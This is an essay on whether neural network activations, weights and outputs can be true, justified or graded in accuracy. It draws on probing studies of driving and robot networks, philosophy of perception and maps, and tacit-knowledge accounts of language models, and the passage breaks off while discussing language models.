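# Truth, justification and graded accuracy as standards for what neural networks represent

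## What there is to evaluate in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number. A computer adjusts these numbers until the function does some job well, such as recognising objects in photographs, steering a robot or writing text. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, evaluates beliefs by whether they are true and whether they rest on good grounds, and degrees of confidence by whether they are too high or too low. Philosophers developed these standards for people, whose beliefs can usually be put into sentences. Between its input and its output, a network computes long lists of numbers rather than sentences. It is not obvious which of those numbers, if any, the standards apply to, and the same puzzle arises for brains.

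### How an input becomes an output

Take a camera image. It enters the network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A greyscale photograph of a cat in Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, comes to about 1.5 million of them. They go to a first layer of units. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, writes the step as

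$$a_n^{l} = g\Big(\sum_m w_{nm}^{l}\, a_m^{l-1}\Big)$$

Here $a_n^{l}$ is the value of unit $n$ in layer $l$, $w_{nm}^{l}$ is the weight on the connection to it from unit $m$ in the previous layer, and $g$ is the fixed function, often one that replaces any negative sum with zero. The next layer does the same with these values, and so on to the last layer, whose values are the output. The units' values for this one image are the activations.

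*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a toy network small enough to follow by hand. The network receives two pairs of items and has to tell whether both pairs contain matching items or neither does. Two units in its first layer process the first pair, one with weights 1 and −1 and the other with weights −1 and 1. Each unit outputs its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. If the items are 1 and 0, the sums are 1 and −1, so the activations are 1 and 0. If the items are 1 and 1, both activations are 0. The two activations are therefore equal exactly when the two items are the same, and the later layers use this.

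A real network gets its weights from training, whereas the toy network's weights were set by a person who knew what they were for. During training, a formula called the loss turns the gap between the output and the right answer into a single number, which is larger for worse outputs. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and the learning rule moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The computer repeats this over a very large number of examples. Duede describes the goal as reducing the average loss over the whole range of cases from which the training examples come.

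In the standard case, the loss depends only on the network's output, so it doesn't specify what the middle layers should represent. A network with a low average loss can still produce a terrible output for one image, or for a whole kind of image that the training data lacked.

### Weights, activations, outputs and probes

There are at least four things here that one might hold up against the world.

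Only the weights last from one input to the next, so whatever a network has learned permanently must be in them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this to the way people believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Chalmers suggests that a network would hold a lasting state of that sort in its weights and a currently active judgement in its activations. This does not show that any particular weight represents anything, and Duede doubts that any does. Duede thinks a trained network resembles a highly idealised scientific model, which represents its subject as a whole although most of its parts individually correspond to nothing in that subject. The argument depends on the claim that nobody can look at the middle layers and see what rules they follow. Experiments since 2023, covered in the next few pages, have weakened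 this argument as it applies to activations, but they give much less reason to look for meaning in a single weight. Geiger and colleagues also expect that a single unit will seldom carry content. The carrier may be more like a region in the space of possible activation patterns.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that a message is informative only relative to a scheme for decoding it, as a signal flag is informative only with a code book. The same applies to a single activation pattern, the list of numbers that a network produces for one image. Harding therefore treats the whole family of patterns that a network produces across a task as the primary carrier of information, and a single pattern as one message within it. If that is right, anyone who asks whether one activation pattern is accurate has already assumed a way of reading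 it.

The output looks easier to evaluate, because people decide in advance what it means. If engineers train a unit to give the probability that a pedestrian is present, and connect it to the brakes on that understanding, a value of 0.8 means a probability of 0.8, at least to the engineers.

The last thing to evaluate is a probe's reading. To make a probe, researchers run the trained network on inputs for which they know the right answer, record the activations, and train a small separate model to predict the answer from them. They then test the probe on new inputs. The network's own weights don't change. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, from October 2026, has a good example.

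That study concerns a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. Two probes, each trained for a different range, estimated the distance to the object the arm should pick up from the network's activations. Their errors were about 1.3 cm when the object was within 15 cm and about 3.6 cm when it was between 15 and 70 cm away. A single probe for the full range did worse on the same activations, so part of any error may come from the probe rather than the network. The researchers also found that the network encodes distance along two nearly perpendicular directions in the space of activations, one coarse and one fine, so the encoded distance need not be a single number stored in one place.

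A model can also give a wrong answer when the right one can be recovered from its activations. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make images that differed in only one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was there, at distances from 5 to 50 metres. They asked six small models that take in images and answer in words questions like "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" Probes on the activations detected whether a pedestrian was there nearly perfectly up to 20 metres and less well from 30 metres on. In some cases, across the several things tested, a probe could recover the right answer but the model still answered wrongly. The paper calls this a cognitive failure, and uses "perceptual failure" for cases where the probes could not find the answer in the activations. The probes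 were linear, meaning that they could only take weighted sums, so even in a perceptual failure the information may have been there in a form they could not read.

### What makes a state a representation

None of this shows that an activation pattern represents anything. The image causes the activations, and effects generally carry information about their causes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a racing heart, which carries information about excitement, and green leaves, which carry information about past sunlight. Many machine-learning researchers use "representation" for any state that carries information, and this is harmless for many of their purposes. But a state that merely carries information, like the color of a leaf, can't be mistaken, so there is little point in asking whether it is correct.

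Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds in the same way to faces and to electric sockets that look like faces. If we treat the area only as a carrier of information, it makes no errors, because its activity is excellent evidence that a face or a face-like socket is in view. Its response to the socket is a mistake only if its function is to find people.

Harding proposes that an activation pattern represents a property if it meets three criteria: it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to do its task, and the pattern could at least in principle misrepresent the property. A successful probe establishes only the first. Activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. To test for use, Harding proposes removing the information while leaving everything else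 in the activations unchanged, then checking whether the output gets worse. The test for misrepresentation is to change the activations so that they indicate the correct value, then check whether the output improves. Both tests are idealised, because in practice it is hard to change one piece of information in a pattern without disturbing others.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tried interventions of roughly this kind. They trained probes on an early layer of a driving network to read where it predicted another vehicle would be one to four seconds later, and probes on a later layer to read the car's own planned path. Then they altered the early activations to shift the other vehicle's predicted position. The decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a network trained to copy human drivers, in 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error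 in a simulator, and in 40 of 64 for one built to predict traffic. This is decent evidence that the networks use the early representation, but weaker evidence about misrepresentation, because only 34 of the 181 cases replaced a wrong prediction with the right one. In the rest, the researchers moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the car's way to see whether the plan would adapt. Because the plan was also read by a probe, we cannot tell from these counts how the car would have driven.

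Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a deeper difficulty with attributing error to a network. Suppose a network like their toy one gets every case right except for one pair of different items, which puts the middle units into the state they normally take for matching items. We would naturally say that those units misrepresent the pair, but we could also say that they track "matching, or else this odd pair", which fits the network perfectly and implies no mistake. Geiger and colleagues reply that the first description may still explain more, because it is simpler, or because some larger system treats the response to the odd pair as an error and acts to correct it. Training seems to provide this kind of correction, though only while it lasts. The reply seems reasonable, but it makes whether a state is in error depend partly on which description of the network one has reason to prefer.

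*Representation in large language models* (2025) requires that the system be able to exploit the information, rather than that error be possible. A visitor exploits the information in a map of Toronto by using it to find the way, rather than just using the paper it is printed on. This condition may well be enough for explaining behaviour, but an epistemic standard also needs a difference between getting something right and getting it wrong.

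### Belief, credence and knowledge

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. "It is raining" and its French translation express the same proposition. On one standard view, which Chalmers sets out, propositions are structures made of concepts. On another, a proposition is the set of possible worlds (roughly, ways things might be) in which it is true. On both views, a proposition is true or false. What a state needs to have a proposition as its content is a separate question.

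To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. Belief is one attitude among several, and a system that believes there has been an earthquake is very different from one that wants an earthquake. Credence is belief graded on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone with credence 0.25 in rain today thinks rain has one chance in four. Whether networks believe anything is controversial, partly because the word "belief" suggests a mind. Chalmers proposes a broader class of "generalized" attitudes to avoid this problem, and is willing to include even a thermostat's registration of the temperature.

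Coherence concerns how such states fit together. Beliefs are coherent if they are logically consistent, meaning they could all be true at once. Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. A credence of 0.8 that a pedestrian is ahead is incoherent with a credence of 0.3 that no pedestrian is ahead, because the two should add up to 1. Coherence does not require a match with the world, so a person can have perfectly coherent beliefs about a town that does not exist.

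Knowledge requires more than true belief, since a lucky guess is not knowledge. The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His belief is justified, but it is true by luck, and most philosophers agree that it is not knowledge. Philosophers have disagreed since then about how to amend or replace the traditional analysis.

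### An invented driving case

In an invented example, a network drives a car. On one camera frame, according to the best probe trained so far, the activations in a middle layer encode a distance of 12 metres to an obstacle that is actually 10 metres away. At the same moment, the network outputs a probability of 0.8 that a pedestrian is ahead.

The sentence "the obstacle is 12 metres away" is false, but the engineer wrote it after looking at the probe. The activations themselves may be false in the same way, or "false" may be the wrong word for them and they are just off by two metres. The 0.8 raises a different problem, because a pedestrian is either ahead or not, and it is hard to say which of these would make 0.8 true.

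Accuracy seems to suit the distance better. Whether an error of two metres is large depends on the task. It hardly matters for choosing a lane, but it might matter a great deal for an emergency stop. If the later layers also produce exactly the right braking for an obstacle at 10 metres, it is unclear whether the network has the distance wrong or the probe has the wrong scale.

Calibration compares stated confidence with how often the prediction is correct, so checking the 0.8 requires a group of cases. That group could be every frame on which the output is 0.8, only those at night, or only those from this street, and the results could easily differ.

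We can also ask whether a network's output is justified. Suppose a pedestrian is ahead but hidden from the camera behind a van. The network has an excellent record on frames like this one, but here its output rose to 0.8 because of a human figure painted on a road sign. The high output favours the right answer by luck, much as Smith's belief was true by luck. It might be unjustified because of how it arose on this occasion, or justified because of the network's record. Or a number on an output unit may not be the sort of thing that can be justified or unjustified.

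## What a state needs in order to be true or false

One might say that the activations in the driving case, with their two-metre error, are inaccurate but not false, because only things like sentences and beliefs can be false. Some philosophers hold this view about perception and pictures, and their argument, which has three premises, would also apply to a network's activations.

Premise 1: A proposition is either true or false, and one true proposition is never truer than another.

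Premise 2: A picture, a percept (the state someone is in when seeing or hearing something) or an activation pattern can be more or less accurate.

Premise 3: If a state's fit comes in degrees, then its content, the way it represents things as being, is neither true nor false.

Conclusion: The content of pictures, percepts and activation patterns is not a proposition, and these states are never true or false.

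Premise 1 is standard logic. Premise 2 is hard to deny, since 12 metres is a better estimate than 40 metres when the true value is 10. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3.

### Crane and Kalpokas on perception

The best-known version comes from Crane (2009), in *Is perception a propositional attitude?*, which replies to philosophers such as John Searle. Searle thought that because an experience can be accurate or inaccurate, its content must be a proposition. When someone sees a grey cat on a mat, the experience is accurate if the cat and the mat are the way they look, so on Searle's view its content is the proposition that the cat is on the mat. Crane agrees that the experience represents the world but rejects the inference: "Accuracy is not truth since accuracy admits of degrees and truth does not."

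Crane also argues from logic. We can negate a proposition or join it to another with "or", but no picture is the negation of a picture of a cat on a mat, and Crane thinks experiences are like pictures in this respect. Someone might object that we can negate a sentence that gives the picture's content. Crane replies that describing a content is different from being that content. This seems right, and it applies to probes too. The engineer's sentence "the obstacle is 12 metres away" may describe what the activations represent even if they have nothing like the sentence's structure.

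Kalpokas (2020), in *Perception as a propositional attitude*, answers that accuracy might consist of truths. A description of a room is more accurate if more of its propositions are true, and Kalpokas thinks the same goes for a picture of the room or the experience of seeing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. On Kalpokas's view, the experience is partly accurate because it represents one true proposition, that there are two lines, and one false proposition, that their lengths differ.

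Kalpokas points out that if experiences can't be negated, it follows only that they can't have negative propositions as their content. They might still have simple ones, such as "this is a book". Kalpokas also suggests that if perceptual content were not propositional, no sentence could describe it properly, because the sentence would give it the wrong structure. This is less convincing, since we describe melodies and chairs in sentences without implying that they are built like sentences.

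Counting true propositions doesn't capture how far off a mistake is. Suppose a light brown table looks dark brown to one person and black to another. Both have the colour wrong, so the count is the same, but dark brown is closer. Kalpokas considers this case in a footnote and gives two answers. If the question is whether the table is light brown, both experiences are equally wrong. If for some purpose we want to rank them, we can rank sentences in the same way, since "The table is dark brown" is false but closer to the truth than "The table is black".

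The point about sentences is a stronger objection to premise 3 than the counting is. Everyone agrees that "The table is dark brown" is true or false, yet it can also be close to the facts or far from them. So a percept or an activation pattern's being close or far off doesn't show that it lacks a truth value. This leaves Crane's more modest claim that having accuracy conditions is not enough to show that a state has a proposition as its content. Kalpokas accepts this claim and notes that some readers may take Crane to be claiming nothing more, although Crane's later work goes further.

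Some of the disagreement is about words. Mendelovici notes that the philosopher David Papineau uses "truth conditions" broadly enough to include conditions of accuracy. *Truth or accuracy?* (2020) argues that philosophers of perception had no good reason to switch from talking about truth to talking about accuracy, and that the switch harms the view that experiences have content.

### Burge's wider notion

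The American philosopher Tyler Burge uses the word "veridical" to cover both truth and accuracy. A state is veridical if things are as it represents them. *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) explains that, on Burge's account, every representation in perception, thought or language has conditions under which it is correct. *Reflecting Nature* calls veridical propositions true and veridical percepts accurate. On this usage, saying that a percept isn't true doesn't imply that it misrepresents anything.

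According to Altschul (2015), in *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem*, if someone sees an object as red, the percept is veridical if and only if that object caused it and the object is red. In one of Burge's examples, a percept is not veridical even though the visual system is working normally. When the brightness of the image on the retina changes abruptly, either the surface has changed or the lighting has. Blurred edges usually come from shadows, so the visual system treats a sharp edge as a sign of a change in the surface. If someone shines a spotlight with very sharp edges on a pavement, the lit patch therefore looks as though it has a different colour or material.

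The pavement either has a different colour there or it doesn't, so this condition isn't graded. Burge therefore separates percepts from propositions by their structure rather than by degrees of fit. A person can use the concept of a cat to think that cats are mammals when no cat is around. According to the review of Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the perceptual counterpart of a concept can't be used this way, because it only characterises a particular thing that the perceiver is picking out at the time. The distance encoded in the driving network is similar, as far as the probe shows, because it is always the distance of whatever is in front of the camera now.

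The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that Burge stipulates that perceptual content has this structure of picking out and characterising. Schwarz also remarks in passing that any condition for accuracy automatically has some logical structure, which bears on Crane's argument from logic. The condition divides possible situations into those that meet it and those that don't, and the situations that don't are its negation. So although nobody can draw the negation of a picture, the condition under which the picture is accurate has a negation.

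It is less clear that a network's middle layers have the function of being accurate at all. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), Burge says the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done". The loss used in training, by contrast, usually penalises bad outputs, so the middle layers need to be accurate only as far as accuracy improves the outputs.

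Some philosophers deny that even human experiences can be accurate or inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* describes Charles Travis's version of this view. If you see Sid and Pia touch hands at the dinner table, you may take them to be having an affair. For Travis, the experience only presents them touching hands, and any mistake is in how you take it. The encyclopedia also points out that a car in the driveway can mislead you into thinking that your neighbour is at home, though nobody would call the car inaccurate. An activation pattern could mislead a network's later layers in the same way. The natural reply is that the car wasn't put there to inform anyone, whereas training has shaped the earlier layers to produce a pattern that the later layers can treat as a distance, and the later layers to treat it that way. The pattern can then be wrong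 about the distance, but this reply depends on evidence about how the network uses the pattern, which a probe alone doesn't provide.

### Maps, and two meanings of "propositional"

Maps are a useful test because they are neither sentences nor pictures. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, Camp (2018) distinguishes a map's content, the information it carries, from its format, which is how the mapping system combines pieces of information and how people extract them. Whether a map is propositional depends on whether "propositional" refers to its content or its format.

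Suppose a proposition is a set of possible situations. A map with the post office north of the park rules out every situation in which it is south of the park, so the map has a proposition as its content. A photograph does too, since a very long sentence could give the colour of each tiny square, and anyone could rebuild the photograph from it. On this definition the conclusion of the opening argument is wrong, and an activation pattern has propositional content as soon as there is a definite condition under which it is correct. But Camp thinks this definition makes the question trivial, because it puts everything that can be true or false in one class and leaves the differences between maps and sentences unexplained.

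Camp therefore looks for a kind of structure that propositions have and other representations might lack. Philosophers and linguists have proposed several accounts of how the parts of a proposition combine. Camp finds that on all of the leading ones the combining operation has four features:

- It is digital: it takes a small number of separate elements, typically one or two.
- It is universal, or nearly so: it can combine a very wide range of elements, so a language lets people say almost anything of almost anything.
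- It is asymmetrical: the elements play different roles, which is why "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" differ.
- It is recursive: the result can go back into the same operation, as when a whole sentence becomes part of a longer one.

Maps do badly on these criteria. Placing a marker on a map always means that the object or property is at that location, so the operation is far from universal. A map can't convey merely that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, because the mapmaker has to put the marker somewhere. Some maps do have layers, such as one Camp describes in which hue shows the most common disease in an area, the strength of the colour shows how frequent it is, and texture shows how reliable the data are. The texture qualifies the other information, but only because of what texture stands for on that map. Rearranging the same markers never produces a difference like the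 one between Bob loving Mary and Mary loving Bob. A map also shows all the spatial relations among its markers at once. Moving the post office on the map changes its distance from the park, the school and the station together, whereas someone with a list of separate statements about locations would have to infer each distance.

Camp still allows that maps can be true. Two theories, one by Ian Pratt and one by Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi, assign truth conditions to certain simple kinds of map. Camp grants that both get these conditions largely right, and objects only to the sentence-like structure they attribute to maps. Camp also concedes that people often assess maps for truth, usually relative to some purpose, and that calling a book accurate is often at least as natural as calling it true. So ordinary usage doesn't reserve "true" for things in sentence form and "accurate" for everything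 else.

A state can therefore be truth-apt without being built like a sentence. This matters for networks because the usual reason for denying that activations are true or false is that they don't look like sentences. Camp points out that physically different systems can share a format, so a question about format is not about the underlying machinery. Activations are lists of numbers, but those numbers could implement something sentence-like or something map-like. The real network described earlier, which moves a robot arm, seems closer to a map. It encodes the distance to an object along particular directions in activation space, so a position along one of them stands for a distance, much as a position on a map stands for a place. This impression is based on only one quantity, though, and a network might use different formats for different things.

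### What a blank space means

*Predication and cartographic representation* (Rescorla 2009) argues that maps and sentences work differently. If a map uses a marker for mountains, it represents places without the marker as having no mountains. In logical notation, "F(a)" means that the object *a* has the property F, and it leaves open whether anything else has F. "Ben Nevis is a mountain" therefore gives no information about Norfolk, but a map with a mountain symbol on Ben Nevis and none on Norfolk represents Norfolk as having no mountains. Rescorla concludes that attaching a marker to a location is a different operation from applying a predicate to a name.

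On Casati and Varzi's theory, the blue areas of a map are true only if the corresponding places have water and all other places lack it. Rescorla objects that no ordinary predicate works that way. Pratt instead explains the meaning of the blank areas by a general habit, which people also follow in language, of assuming that whatever isn't mentioned is absent.

Camp is inclined to side with Pratt here, at least for many maps, and doubts that the contrast with language is as sharp as Rescorla claims. If you sketch the route from a hotel to a party and mark a petrol station just before a crucial left turn, nobody will infer that there are no other petrol stations on the way. Readers can infer much more from blank areas on a published road map, because they expect it to be complete.

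The same question arises about zeros in networks. In the toy network that compares pairs of items, both units in the first layer are at zero exactly when the items match, so their inactivity indicates a match. In a large network, a zero may just mean that a weighted sum came out negative, and perhaps no later layer uses it as a sign of anything.

Suppose the driving network keeps something like a map of the street, a grid of cells in which high activation marks an obstacle. A pedestrian is standing behind the parked van, but the cell for that spot is blank. If blank means empty, the grid is wrong about that cell, but if it means only that the network has detected nothing there, the grid is incomplete and not wrong. To find out which it means, we would have to look at how the later layers use blank cells. If they plan a path through the cell behind the van just as they would through open road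 in full view, they are treating blank as empty. They aren't if they slow the car down near blank cells hidden from the camera. So whether a given pattern of activations is false can depend on the rest of the network.

### Twelve metres, give or take

The probe in the driving case gives 12 metres for an obstacle that is 10 metres away. "The obstacle is 12 metres away" is false if we take it as exact. "The obstacle is within 3 metres of 12" is true of any distance from 9 to 15 metres, so it is true here, but "The obstacle is within 1 metre of 12" is false. Perhaps the graded accuracy of the reading is just many truths and falsehoods like these.

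For a single quantity, this works surprisingly well. Let $r$ be the reading, $d$ the actual distance, and $T_k$ the proposition that the obstacle is within $k$ metres of $r$. Then

$$T_k \text{ is true exactly when } |r-d| \le k$$

Here $T_k$ is true for every tolerance of 2 metres or more and false for every smaller one. The smallest tolerance for which it is true equals the error. So anyone who knows which of these propositions are true can work out the size of the error, and vice versa.

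This also repairs Kalpokas's idea of counting truths. If the tolerances are every whole number of metres from 1 to 20, a reading of 12 makes 19 of the 20 propositions true, and a reading of 15 makes 16 of them true. The closer reading gets the higher count, and the same method would work for the brown table if we had a scale of colours.

However, the scores depend on which tolerances we choose. If we use 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 metres, the reading of 12 scores 80% and the reading of 15 scores 40%, compared with 95% and 80% before. The propositions don't determine the right spacing, so we have to decide how much each extra metre of error matters, which is a judgement about degrees of accuracy. The better reading still scores higher here, but with more than one quantity even the ranking can change. If one network is slightly wrong about an obstacle's distance and another about its direction, which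 one scores higher depends on how many propositions of each kind are on the list.

It is also unclear which of these propositions the activations represent. The reading of 12 doesn't specify a tolerance, and if we could choose any tolerance, we could make every reading true by choosing a wide enough one, such as 100 metres. An engineer could set a tolerance for a particular purpose, but then the truth of the reading would depend on the engineer. It would be better to find a tolerance in the network's own processing. Suppose the later layers produce exactly the same braking for every encoded distance from 9 to 15 metres. Then we can reasonably say that the content for the network is "between 9 and 15 metres away", which is true. If the braking instead changes smoothly with the encoded distance, no tolerance stands out, and there may be no definite answer to whether the state is true, even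 though the error is 2 metres in both cases.

The tolerances so far also don't depend on the direction of the error. A reading of 8 metres would be as far off as a reading of 12, but the car would brake too early rather than too late. We can fix this by adding propositions such as "the obstacle is at least as far away as the reading", which is false for 12 and true for 8. This proposition probably matters most for an emergency stop.

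The loss of a smooth scale is harder to remedy. Suppose engineers train a network directly on distance, using a learning rule that depends on small improvements in the reading. If an obstacle is 10 metres away and the reading improves from 12 to 11 metres, the squared error falls from 4 to 1. The proposition that the obstacle is within 3 metres of the reading is true both before and after, so its truth value gives the learning rule no information about the improvement. We could instead track whether the reading falls within each possible tolerance, but adding up those results just reconstructs the error.

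The translation into truths preserves the size of any one error and shows that graded accuracy and truth are compatible. But it can't replace the measure of accuracy well, because it relies on that measure. It also doesn't extend to the network's other output, the probability of 0.8 that a pedestrian is ahead, which grades confidence rather than closeness to some quantity in the street. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a person can't tell whether a sound comes from a coyote or a human baby. Some philosophers think that experiences that include this kind of uncertainty have no accuracy conditions.

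### What the weights hold

Everything so far concerns activations and outputs. The weights are the same whether the obstacle is 10 metres away, 50 metres away or absent, so they can't be right or wrong about the present scene. If they are true or false about anything, it must be something more lasting, such as where the Eiffel Tower is or how pedestrians generally behave.

Tacit knowledge, an idea the philosopher Martin Davies set out in 1990, is one way to make sense of this. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models. Davies meant it to fall between a program that has a rule written down and looks it up when needed, and a system whose behaviour merely fits a rule. Fitting a rule is a very weak condition. If a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly, it might fit "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well, and we can't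 tell from its behaviour what goes on inside.

Davies's main requirement, causal systematicity, is that the internal causes should match the pattern in the behaviour. Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". It may answer "Paris" to both "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of". If it has memorised each sentence separately, each answer has its own cause, and the network has no tacit knowledge of where the tower is. If one internal mechanism produces all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, and another produces all those about the Brandenburg Gate, we can attribute to the network the rule that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. We can distinguish the two cases by intervening on the network, since altering a shared mechanism should change the answers to all the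 Eiffel Tower sentences, while altering the cause of one memorised answer should change only that answer.

The inputs and outputs must also mean something, which is easy to grant when they are words. Finally, inputs with similar meanings must share some property that sends them to the same mechanism. Davies thought neural networks fail this last requirement. A network's activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from those in "a cup of coffee", so inputs about coffee might not all share a single pattern.

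Budding replies that the account doesn't need an identical pattern. A modern language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. If similar lists lead to the same later processing, they play the role Davies gave to the shared property. Similarity alone doesn't guarantee the same processing, so whether it occurs has to be tested empirically.

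Budding's evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They gave a language model a prompt about a fact and corrupted its activations until it no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Activations in certain middle layers were especially important. Next they edited weights in one of those layers so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to paraphrases and related questions. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it.

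Budding calls this evidence preliminary, which seems fair. The edits spread to paraphrases, as we would expect if the answers had a common cause but not if the model had memorised separate sentences. But while a successful edit shows that changing these weights is enough to change the answers, it doesn't quite show that the original fact was stored there, since a new mechanism could override an old one elsewhere.

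The experiment also shows that "knowledge" is a misleading word for what Davies defined. After the edit, one internal cause still explains a whole family of answers, so by Davies's requirements the model should have tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, which is false and so cannot be known. The account seems to pick out a lasting state that we can describe with a proposition, whether or not the proposition is true. Budding acknowledges the controversy over the word and sets aside whether such states amount to knowledge in any stronger sense.

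This is a fairly indirect way for weights to be true or false, because the proposition comes from the pattern of inputs and outputs that the mechanism explains. Budding, following Davies, doesn't require the mechanism itself to have a readable meaning. The method also differs from training probes to separate true statements from false ones in a model's activations, because its aim is to find lasting causes of behaviour rather than a signal of truth.

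### Do propositions need inner sentences?

The philosopher Paul Churchland drew a much more radical conclusion from neural networks. His account of knowledge, as *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) points out, gives accuracy of representation much of the role that truth usually has, and he developed it first for artificial networks, as the best available model of the brain. McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, reads Churchland's book *A Neurocomputational Perspective* as an attempt to transform the part of epistemology that evaluates knowledge, which he had earlier hoped to eliminate.

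Lynne Rudder Baker reviewed that book in 1992 and argued that Churchland had conflated what knowledge is with the mechanisms that encode it. The blogger VR quotes the passage in *Eliminative Materialism and Neuroscientific Successors* (2006). Baker allows that if the brain is a neural network, there may be no sentences in it. In that case, we should stop explaining belief and knowledge as relations to sentences in the brain, but what people know could still be propositional.

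The objection is good, and the tacit-knowledge account illustrates it. Budding agrees that nothing in a language model's weights looks like the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", but still finds grounds for attributing the proposition to the model. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* similarly says that activations have no natural interpretation as relations to structures with content, but that this doesn't rule out interpreting them that way.

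VR goes further than Baker and holds that any state that can be true or false is in effect a propositional attitude, a state like belief that someone has towards a proposition. Whether this is right depends on Camp's distinction. If propositions are sets of possible situations, VR is right almost by definition, but if they have the structure of predication, a map of a town is a counterexample.

A commenter called BDK, defending Churchland, asks VR what truth adds to a model's fit to the world. One answer is that we can know how well a model fits the world without knowing what it rules out. A grid with a blank cell behind a van may fit the street very well overall, but we still need to know whether the blank cell rules out a pedestrian there.

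Baker's objection shows that "no propositional knowledge" does not follow from "no inner sentences", but it gives no reason to think that everything in a network's weights corresponds to some proposition. For example, the driving network's weights also contain whatever keeps the car in its lane around a bend. There may be no rule about bends for which a single internal cause explains all the steering that fits the rule. If so, Davies's test would not identify any proposition that could be true or false.

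## Whether language models contain states that are true or false

A language model is a better place to look for propositions than a network that steers a car, because most of its inputs are sentences. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer revises these lists, partly by copying information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then uses the last token's list to compute a probability for each possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). In the main phase of training, the learning rule adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next at each point in an enormous body of text. Developers usually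 then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers.

Many of the sentences a language model takes in and produces are true or false, but it doesn't follow that any of its internal states are.

### Representing a sentence and marking it as true

Suppose a model is given the sentence "The city of Paris is in Australia". To continue the text sensibly, it probably has to encode this false claim. Encoding the claim isn't a mistake, just as it isn't a mistake for a person to understand the sentence. The model would be making a mistake if its activations also marked the sentence as true and later layers relied on that mark. If its activations marked the sentence as false, the mark would be correct.

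A mark of this sort is about a sentence, but states about other things could also be true or false, like the driving network's encoded distance, which is about an obstacle. Chalmers describes a 2021 experiment in which Belinda Li and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of a small imaginary world and trained probes to decode facts about it, such as whether the chest contains the key. A state that represents the key as being in the chest is true if the key is there. A model could have many such states and no general mark for truth, so failing to find a mark wouldn't show that the model represents nothing truly.

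In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied a case where a model must represent something without endorsing it. If a text says that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, a capable model answers "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. They found that one part of the activations holds the colour and another part selects which colour to read, depending on the question. They then moved the colour part from a run about Anna's belief into a run about reality, and vice versa. According to the study's web page, this shifted the answer 87% to 95% of the way towards the transplanted colour in three models, compared with a floor of 3%.

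The part of the activations that holds the colour therefore seems not to mark whether the colour is real or only believed. "Blue" there is not yet a claim about the cup, so it can't be false. Whether the model is wrong about the cup depends on how the rest of the network uses the colour.

### The objection that models only predict tokens

Some critics think language models contain no states that could be true or false. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) that the models represent statistical associations among tokens rather than the world. On their view, a high probability for a token shows that the token is frequent or fits the text, and a low one shows a lack of precedent, but neither shows that the model knows or doubts anything. Herrmann and Levinstein quote a similar argument by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, that a bare language model doesn't really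 know anything because it only predicts sequences.

The critics seem to be right about output probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give some probability to "Canberra", some to "a" (as in "a planned city") and some to "located". In a story about a confused tourist, "Sydney" might get the most. So the probability of the token "Canberra" is not the model's credence that Canberra is the capital.

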